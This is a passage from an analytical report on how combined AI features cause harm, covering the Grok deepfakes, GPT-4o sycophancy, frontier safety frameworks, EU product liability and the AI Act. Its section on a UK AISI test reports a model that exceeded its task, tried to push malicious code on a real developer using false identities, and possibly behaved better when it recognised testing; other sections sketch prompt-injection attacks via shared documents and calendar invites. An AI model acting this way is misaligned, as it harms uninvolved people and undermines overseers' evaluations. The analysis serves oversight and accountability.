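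In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress real people in photos or put them in sexual poses. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

X first focused on the people making the requests. In early January, its Safety account warned of consequences for anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content", as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Those people deserve blame, but X could punish them only after the image existed, and X did not explain in the warning why Grok had produced the image.

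xAI pledged to improve Grok's safeguards. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit images on the service. The pledge therefore did not end the harm, although the finding does not show whether the images were as common as before.

Regulators responded much faster than they had to the shared links. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That month, Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD (2026), examined whether X had broken the country's data protection law. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and the European Commission is conducting another. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took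 effect in early December.

The Commission's case raises a question of scope similar to those in bug bounty rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual reports it had published under this law. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's discussion of child protection was mostly about checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which do little to protect a child whose photo someone else has posted.

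Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, because each of the three available versions was either part of X's service or a related system. Her full study has not been published yet, and the Commission may interpret the law differently. If she is right, X already had a legal duty to look for this combination and avoided that duty by describing its service too narrowly. A regulator can reject such a description, while a researcher can do little about the scope of a bug bounty.

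### Who could have seen the combinations

In each episode, one company, or two companies with the same owner, controlled the relevant features. The gaps in responsibility for the risks were therefore between teams, rather than between suppliers as with MCP.

| Episode | Who could have seen the risk before launch | Change that ended or limited the harm | Who controlled that change |
|---|---|---|---|
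| GPT-4o update | The Model Behavior team, which tried the combined model | A return to the March version | The teams that ran ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT shared links | The designers of the sharing window | Removal of the checkbox | OpenAI, as publisher of the pages |
| Grok images on X | Grok's safety staff and the authors of X's risk reports | None that clearly ended it | X and xAI |

The Model Behavior team came closest to preventing the harm. It tested the finished model instead of the separate changes, and it noticed a problem that the measurements did not show. But other people controlled the model's release, and they had numbers that supported releasing it.

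The designers of the sharing window almost certainly knew about the combination, since the checkbox existed to connect shared pages with search engines. They seem to have misjudged how people would understand it. They could have found this out by asking a few users what they expected the box to do. Problems with Meta's public feed were also in the news by mid-June, about six weeks before OpenAI removed its option.

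OpenAI's head of information security announced the removal, although no attacker was involved. Leaked conversations resemble a data breach closely enough for a security team to see them as its responsibility. Flattery by a model does not resemble a breach, and OpenAI had to change its launch rules before anyone could treat it as a reason to stop a launch.

Grok's safety team may have been too small to notice problems. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that the team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

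### Whether these were simply bad features

Calling these harms compositional may be too generous to the companies. Some features are bad by themselves, and a company can make a poor decision sound like bad luck by attributing the harm to unexpected interactions.

This objection fits the Grok case. A tool that undresses a real person on request does harm even if only the requester sees the picture, and sexual images of children are illegal whether or not anyone publishes them. The risk was not compositional, because the editing tool alone created it. Public replies made the harm much worse by spreading the images, but Grok could still have made the same pictures in private without them. Vergnolle argues that the makers deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her evidence about motive includes unproven claims from lawsuits, but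 the case against the editing tool does not depend on it.

The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry, and that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how developers train models. The March version was already sycophantic, and the April changes probably strengthened that tendency, which makes this partly an ordinary model failure. Testing the finished model for sycophancy would have been worthwhile whether the problem came from the combination of changes or from the existing tendency.

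The objection is weaker for shared links. The checkbox was a poor idea that few people had any use for, but Anthropic's explanation of the Claude leak involved no such checkbox, only a public link that someone had posted where a search engine could find it. Removing the checkbox therefore left the underlying combination of public links and search engines in place. OpenAI's current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, says that shared pages are not meant for search engines but are not private either. Anyone who has a link from a personal account can open it. Links from business accounts open only for eligible members of the same workspace, so a stranger who finds one in a search can't read the conversation.

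## What frontier safety frameworks count as the developer's risk

In a frontier safety framework, a developer commits to looking for severe dangers itself, usually before it releases a model, rather than waiting for an outsider to report them as in a bug bounty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. The frameworks show which risks these companies accept as their own, and whether a combination of features could be among them.

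### The three frameworks in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet new laws, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the newest of the four versions on the company's *Frontier Safety* page.

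| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | Models, together with the safeguards around them and, for one threshold, their access | Models and agents, tested with supporting tools | "High-impact capabilities" of frontier models |
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research in sensitive fields | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | In version 3.0: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1 merged the last two |
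| Severity threshold | Catastrophe, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks |
| Trigger for a new assessment | Every three to six months, and for certain more capable or riskier models | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in deployment | In version 3.0: a new model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance |
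| Sign-off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's framework sets a misalignment threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A system meets this threshold only if people rely on it heavily, it has "extensive access to sensitive assets", and it can act independently and conceal what it does. The threshold depends partly on combinations, since the same model may fall below it without access to important systems but meet it once somebody connects them.

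OpenAI also looks beyond the bare model. It tries to measure the most an adversary could get out of a model, including with good supporting software, so its testers can find some dangers that appear only when a model has tools. But they choose tools that suit the attack they are measuring, and these may not be the calendar and email connectors that customers switch on.

### Whether a new feature triggers an assessment

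The three frameworks differ in how they treat features that a developer adds to an unchanged model, such as a connector to payment systems, a memory that lasts between sessions, or a mode in which the agent acts without asking.

Anthropic publishes its assessments in regular Risk Reports. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed. A new connector doesn't meet that condition because the model is the same, however much the connector adds to what the product can do.

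A second condition, for models that Anthropic uses internally, is based on risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish within 30 days of finding that a model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before. New permissions could raise a model's risk without making it more capable. However, Anthropic makes the comparison with models it has already analysed, and it does not address whether one of those models counts as a new case when it gets new permissions.

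The regular reports have a wider scope. They cover the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions" on a chosen cut-off date, and launching a feature is an action. But Anthropic may publish a report up to 30 days after its cut-off date, and the next report up to six months later. If it launched a dangerous feature the day after one report's cut-off date, about seven months could pass before the public saw an assessment of it.

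Permission modes may receive closer attention than connectors. Anthropic commits to keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If a new mode removed one of those safeguards, Anthropic would have to disclose the change, generally in the next report. A connector could give the model access to much more private data without changing any of those safeguards.

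Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, also reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships. At least one kind of new use of an old model therefore has a named reviewer. This wouldn't help the small firm with the calendar assistant, which connects its tools without negotiating a contract.

OpenAI has the clearest rule on features. Its framework can apply to an existing model after a significant change in how the company deploys it, and OpenAI lists significant new features as an example. This holds only if the change means that the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. A memory feature or a permission mode could meet this condition.

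The deployment must also have a plausible chance of reaching one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. A connector that let an agent control industrial equipment might qualify, while a calendar connector almost certainly would not. OpenAI's staff make that judgement, and they may make it about each feature separately. The rule doesn't require them to list the existing features that the new one might combine with.

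Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework required a further assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Whether adding a connector meets this condition depends on whether one counts the model's capabilities or the system's. In Spera's terms, an email connector adds a capability to the system without making the model better at anything. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the 2026 update restructured the section on managing risk, so the current wording may differ.

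The best-known assessment of 2026 began with a model, OpenAI's upcoming Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI reached that conclusion within days of seeing new internal test results. This shows that a framework can produce a fast response when the danger appears in a model's scores, but a dangerous combination of old features would produce no new score unless somebody thought to test it.

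### Two known incidents under the frameworks

The Files API leak, in which Claude sent a user's conversation to a stranger's account, is not severe enough to fall under Anthropic's frontier safety framework, which covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts "address other concerns", but neither fits the leak well. The Usage Policy sets rules for customers, and this customer had only asked for a summary of a document. The framework names no process for ordinary flaws in Anthropic's own products.

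OpenAI's framework would exclude such a leak for a similar reason, since the leak clearly was not severe by OpenAI's definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions, all of which a risk must meet: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The leak was plausible, since Rehberger demonstrated it, and testers could measure how often it worked. Its novelty is debatable, but it was irreversible in one sense, because nobody can make a stranger forget a private conversation.

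Google DeepMind's framework addresses severe risks from a model's high-impact capabilities. Claude needed no exceptional ability to upload a file, so this framework would exclude the leak even if it had affected many more people.

The GPT-4o update is a harder test because millions of people used the model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, ten days after it adopted the current version of its framework. That version dropped persuasion as a category, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

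Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to some kinds of persuasion, but argued that OpenAI still has to do its part. His objection is reasonable, but restoring the old category might not have caught the update. The category's highest threshold was for a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief they would normally resist. A sycophantic model can do harm with much less skill, by agreeing with what a user already believes.

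OpenAI's framework also covers changes to existing models, but small updates count only when they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Flattery is not a gain in any category that OpenAI tracks, so the framework gave nobody a reason to stop the update's launch.

Anthropic's policy would also exclude an episode like this, though it mentions societal impacts research, and the people doing that research might study it. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to covering it. Version 3.0 included a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and would be likely to cause severe harm as a result. A flattering model used by hundreds of millions of people might strengthen beliefs on that scale. But severe harm would be difficult to show before launch, since OpenAI's own early tests found mostly satisfied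 users.

### A combination that could cause severe harm

Combined features can also cause large harms. Suppose a company offers an office assistant that can read and rewrite documents that firms share with one another, change business records through a connector, and run in a mode where it acts without asking.

An attacker puts instructions in one shared document. The assistant copies them into other documents, which spread them to more firms, and uses the connector to corrupt each firm's records. Without the document feature, the attacker would have to reach each firm separately. Without the connector, the instructions would spread but could not change the records. Without the automatic mode, employees could refuse each change, although many might approve it.

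If such an attack affected 200,000 firms and cost each $1 million, the total would be $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's severity threshold. These figures are invented, and a real attack might fail in most firms or stop spreading early. But part of the mechanism already exists in Håkon Måløy's self-copying Word instructions.

OpenAI might still miss this combination if it tested only the model. To rate a model's cyber capability as high, the company looks for skills such as automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The office assistant can do damage without these skills, just by following instructions and using features its maker gave it. A less capable model with a connector could therefore do more damage than a more capable model without one.

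The rule about significant new features could close this gap if OpenAI's staff recognised that adding the last feature made the combination dangerous. They would have to consider how documents travel between customers, which no test of a single account would show. If the connector came from another company, OpenAI might not know that customers had installed it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

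Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer weighs a model's properties against the settings in which people use it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with them. Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

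The report covers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally than the other two. The misalignment argument rests on claims about the models, for example that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and on claims about safeguards. These safeguards include reviewing records of what models have done, running models in sandboxes and blocking certain actions.

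Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice, but describes its safeguards against the resulting harm as only "somewhat likely" to work. It concentrates on its own use of the models. One sub-claim covers harm through customers' use, which Anthropic considers less likely to cause catastrophe than internal use.

This emphasis makes sense for the threat, because a model inside Anthropic might be able to interfere with the training of its successors. But as a result, the most detailed part of the report has little to do with the connectors and permissions that customers choose.

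Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

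They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This reassurance is fragile because capabilities are the part of the argument most likely to change. A better model would weaken it, and wider access might too, since a model with modest abilities can do more damage when it can reach more systems. Anthropic would then have to rely more on the safeguards that METR found less persuasive.

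Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not inspect the company's permissions or monitoring systems themselves, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

### The UK test with the internet switched on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw more directly how a model and its settings can combine. In July 2026, it gave several models a security exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off so that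 AISI could measure what the models could do.

Some models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an uninvolved developer's software project and used false identities to press the developer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

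AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of the exercise, ten of which involved unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while the six other models together did so in one of 79. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes the actions in that one run to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difference suggests that the model mattered as well as the open internet, but the exercise was not a controlled experiment. AISI ran some models more often than others, and some of its instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network that a model needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with those instructions, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route.

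AISI's later experiments are better evidence about the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

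These results make it hard to blame the incident on a confusing test. The test still mattered, because the same model could not have contacted anyone without an internet connection. Changing either the model's conduct or its network access could have prevented the incident.

AISI and Anthropic both accepted this. AISI improved its sandboxes and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly. It also investigated the model's conduct as "an additional dimension" of the incident. By October, it no longer routinely allowed internet access in such tests.

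Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) divides the explanation in much the same way, blaming "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This account also covers three earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had unintended internet access in those tests because an outside company's test environment was set up wrongly.

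The two organisations disagreed more about why newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed exercise. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer models did mention more often that they were being tested. If that is why they behaved well, a developer that relied on the improved scores and relaxed its network controls could recreate the original danger.

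The two organisations divided blame more usefully after the AISI incident than the parties did in many of the product disputes. Neither used one cause to excuse the other, and each repaired the part it controlled. By contrast, Anthropic first classed the Files API leak as a model safety issue and so removed the report from its security programme. Dividing blame was easier after the AISI incident because it was public and both organisations investigated it, whereas a customer who combines two connectors has no such partner.

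The incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers face this danger, since they use models with the safeguards on. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar reasoning in models from other developers, so the underlying weakness is not unique to one product.

### The case for a narrow framework

The developers defend these frameworks as intentionally narrow. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". OpenAI describes its framework as one part of a wider set of safety measures, and Google DeepMind presents its own as a complement to Google's other practices.

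There is a good argument for leaving connectors and memory settings out of frontier safety reports. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and the company's chief executive has to approve each one. If the reports also had to assess every connector and memory setting, the people responsible for preventing a biological attack might spend their time on leaked calendars. Security engineers can fix a leak in days and don't need the chief executive to make it a priority.

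The argument depends on the other processes being adequate, and the public knows less about them. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists content safety policies, a Prohibited Use Policy and stress tests of its systems. Google designed the policies to prevent harmful outputs and misuse of its products. The calendar leak is neither a harmful output in the usual sense nor misuse by the customer.

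Google's Secure AI Framework, its general guidance on good practice for protecting AI systems, comes closer because it recommends assessing risk end to end in the setting where an organisation will use a system. A team that followed this advice for the calendar assistant would have a good chance of finding the leak. But the framework does not appoint anyone to approve a combination of features.

OpenAI has two bug bounty programmes, and after the GPT-4o episode it promised launch rules under which behaviour problems can block a release. Those rules are an improvement because they apply to harms far below the threshold in its Preparedness Framework. But they concern new models, and OpenAI has not said that adding a connector to an old model would start the same review. Anthropic has a security bug bounty as well as the Usage Policy and research mentioned in its framework.

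Outsiders also have limited means of checking how well the frameworks work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, observes that the Risk Reports rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar criticism of that company and calls the framework's new governance section "thin".

Anthropic gives complete copies of its Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It must seek an outside review if a report covers sufficiently capable models and leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were correct.

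These checks could reveal that a Risk Report omitted a catastrophic combination of features. They would not help with a less serious one, because an employee who found the calendar leak would have no policy breach to report. She would have to take it to a product or security team, and the framework does not specify which.

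## How product liability and AI law treat products used together

A company can decline a bug report or leave a leak out of its safety framework, but courts decide whether it owes compensation. Many European courts will soon have a new law to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

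The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December.

### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts judge this expectation by the public at large, not the individual customer. They must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it, including connected ones. If customers predictably add connectors to an assistant, its maker therefore can't defend it by showing that it is safe alone.

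However, a court can't find a combination itself defective. It has to find a defect in at least one of the products, judged in light of the others. When harm arises only from the combination, the court might decide that every maker should have allowed for the other products, or that none needed to. In the second case, the injured person gets no compensation under the directive.

Several other rules matter in disputes between AI vendors and researchers. Foreseeable use includes some careless use, such as mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor that responds to a dangerous combination by adding a warning to its documentation may still be liable. But a product is not defective just because a better one exists, so a rival's clearer permission screen would be useful evidence of a defect but not enough by itself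 to prove one.

### Components and later changes

The directive defines a component as any item built into a product or connected to it. The product's manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it connected the component itself, or authorised or consented to the connection. The component's maker is liable too.

Consent is hard to judge for AI connectors. The European Parliament and Council explain that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them. But they also say that the maker of a smart television sold as including a video app is liable for defects in the app, even though the buyer has to download it from another company's website. A connector that installs with one click from the assistant maker's own marketplace falls between these examples.

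Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, takes on a manufacturer's liability. This might include an IT consultant who adds connectors to an assistant and sells it to small firms. Unless product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

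The same test affects AI products already on sale. They generally stay under the 1985 law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. A vendor that adds a powerful connector could argue that the change was not substantial because the vendor had foreseen it. The vendor would then find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the resulting danger.

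Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Contributing to such software does not count as putting it on the market, and supply by a non-profit organisation is not normally commercial. The exemption therefore probably protects the maintainers of MCP, whose SDKs start whatever program a settings entry specifies. A company that builds an SDK into a commercial product would be liable for the SDK's defects instead, even if it had not reviewed the code.

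### A calendar event that deletes a user's photographs

Suppose a woman in Germany installs a new AI assistant on her home computer in January 2027. The assistant's maker supplies the calendar connector. She adds a program runner, made by a small software company, from the assistant maker's marketplace. Both products first went on sale after the directive began to apply.

A stranger sends her an invitation containing instructions. When she asks the assistant to deal with the week's events, it passes the instructions to the program runner, which deletes her family photographs and business records and sends some private letters to the stranger. She has no backup and pays a recovery firm €900 to restore the photographs. LayerX demonstrated an attack much like this on Claude Desktop, though without a victim.

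She can claim only part of her loss. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, so she can claim the €900. She can't claim for the business records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if she also used it privately. She also can't claim for the letters, because leaking data doesn't destroy it and an invasion of privacy does not by itself create liability.

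The employee whose old chats a stranger obtained through her calendar assistant would therefore have no claim under the directive, however badly the features had combined. She might have one under data protection law, which the directive leaves in place. If the leak had caused her a medically recognised psychological illness, a court would have to decide whether that was a personal injury or only the consequence of a privacy infringement.

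To claim compensation for the photographs, the user must first prove a defect. Her best argument is that the public is entitled to expect an assistant to ask before it lets a stranger's text start a program. The maker sold both the assistant and the calendar connector and listed the runner in its marketplace, so it would struggle to argue that the combination was unforeseeable. The maker might reply that the runner exists to run programs and that its intended users are developers who understand this. The court would have to decide how much protection buyers of such a tool are entitled to expect.

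She must also prove that the defect caused the loss. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of which tool received which text. A company that refuses faces a presumption that its product is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the model works. The court must then presume it unless the company can rebut it.

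These rules would help her considerably, because a model may respond differently to the same invitation the next time. She could rely on the records of what happened instead of having to reproduce it.

The table sets out who might be liable, including the model's developer if that is a separate company.

| Company | Ground for liability | Likely defence | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
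| Assistant's maker | Its product let a calendar entry start a program without asking | The user chose the tools and gave them permission | Whether the public may expect a check at that point |
| Program runner's maker | Its product ran the command without checking where it came from | The runner did what the assistant requested | Whether the runner is defective, given how people use it |
| Model's developer | Its model took the stranger's text for a request | The assistant's design gave the model too much power | Whether a model that strangers can mislead is a defective component |

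If the court finds two of the companies liable, the user can collect the whole €900 from either. The company that pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. The assistant's maker could not do this if it had waived that right by contract and the runner was a component from a small enterprise. This suits compositional harms well because the injured person doesn't have to wait while the companies argue about their shares.

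### The defences that remain

Under the directive, the stranger's crime would not reduce the liability of a company whose defective product contributed to the damage. The same rule applies to other outsiders who contribute, such as someone who exploits a security flaw.

The user's own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation, so a vendor could argue that she consented, as it does when it declines bug reports. Because no contract can limit the vendor's liability to her, it would have to persuade the court that she was careless when she let the runner work without prompts, perhaps weeks earlier and for a different purpose.

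A component's maker can escape liability by proving that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design. This defence fits compositional risks closely, and a model developer would probably use it, arguing that the model's misreading of an invitation did no harm until somebody gave the model a tool for running programs. The defence would help a company such as Anthropic much less when it makes both the model and the application.

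Companies can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to prove for indirect prompt injection, which researchers have demonstrated many times. Anthropic's view that no model can resist every such attack would not support this defence, which concerns whether a company could discover a defect, not whether it could remove one.

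A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software still under its control, including an update. For example, if an AI assistant was sold in January and an update in March first allowed it to combine two tools, the manufacturer couldn't defend itself by showing that the January version was safe.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

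Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 other countries had drafts, and seven had taken only initial steps. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Other countries had still not passed theirs in late November. Austria's government had published a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament either, though it would apply retroactively if passed late. An injured person generally can't sue a private company on the basis of a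 directive alone, so she would have to use the older national rules in the meantime.

Countries may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it, but Reed Smith still found national differences. Finland will not let companies argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will in most cases. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for presuming a defect or causal link in complex cases, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

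### How the AI Act divides duties

The directive deals with compensation, while the EU AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anyone is hurt. The Act contains no legal definition of an agent, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out. If a company builds an agent on somebody else's model, the law treats the model and the surrounding system separately:

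- The model provider must document a general-purpose model and give useful information to companies that build on it. If the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.
- The system provider has detailed duties if the system is high-risk. They include managing risks, keeping logs, protecting against attacks and making human oversight possible.
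- The deployer of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, monitor it and assign people to oversee it.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the duties that apply to an agent depend on where people use it, what it can do and whose rights it affects, rather than on how it works inside. Most customer service agents mainly have to meet transparency rules, for example, while agents that rank job applicants are high-risk. Few duties would apply to an office assistant that only arranges meetings, but it would become high-risk if a firm also used it to choose whom to interview.

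Under the EU AI Act, a firm that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. This makes clear who is responsible when combining products changes a system's purpose in this way, although a small firm may not realise that it has taken on these duties and may lack the technical information to comply.

The Act leaves a gap for the many combinations that do not change an assistant's purpose. The model's developer can document the model correctly, the product team can meet the transparency rules, and the firm can add a calendar connector and use everything as instructed. All three can comply without anyone having to examine what the parts can do together. The gap is smaller for high-risk systems, whose providers must assess the whole system and make written agreements with most suppliers of its tools and components.

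Even then, the provider may not know in advance which tools an agent will combine. Nannini and colleagues describe research finding that the Act assumes separate technical products, stable risks and fixed roles, and that agents fit these assumptions poorly. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour changes in ways its provider cannot trace. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such an inventory would reveal the path from a calendar to a tool that runs programs. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

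The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further on tools than the Act's text does. Its safety chapter, which applies to developers of models with systemic risk, commits signatories to considering the software into which others may integrate a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The chapter also lists access to tools as a source of risk. Signatories therefore shouldn't assess only the model by itself. But the chapter addresses systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, so like the companies' own safety frameworks, it doesn't cover ordinary leaks.

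### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Most of its duties begin in December 2027, but its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

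A researcher's finding triggers the first duty only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so Rehberger's demonstration of the Files API leak would not have been enough. The manufacturer also has to recognise the flaw as a vulnerability in its product. A company that attributes a dangerous combination to the user's configuration may conclude that it has nothing to report.

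The Act covers hosted services only in part. It applies to remote processing that a manufacturer designed or commissioned for its product, if the product would lose a function without it. A desktop assistant and its maker's servers could therefore count as one product. An assistant available only as a website would usually fall outside the Act, though other cybersecurity laws might apply. Another company's hosted calendar would not normally be part of the desktop assistant's product, even if the assistant leaks data through it.

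### Design and warning claims in the United States

In the US, product liability rules come mostly from the states. In a design-defect claim, the injured person typically argues that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable harm, or that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In a failure-to-warn claim, they argue that the seller should have warned them about a foreseeable risk.

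For the program runner, the alternative design might be an approval step before text from a stranger can start a program. A warning might explain that anyone who can add an event to the user's calendar could also run programs on her computer. Product liability usually requires physical injury or damage to other property, so a leaked conversation would be hard to fit into either a design claim or a warning claim, as it is in Europe.

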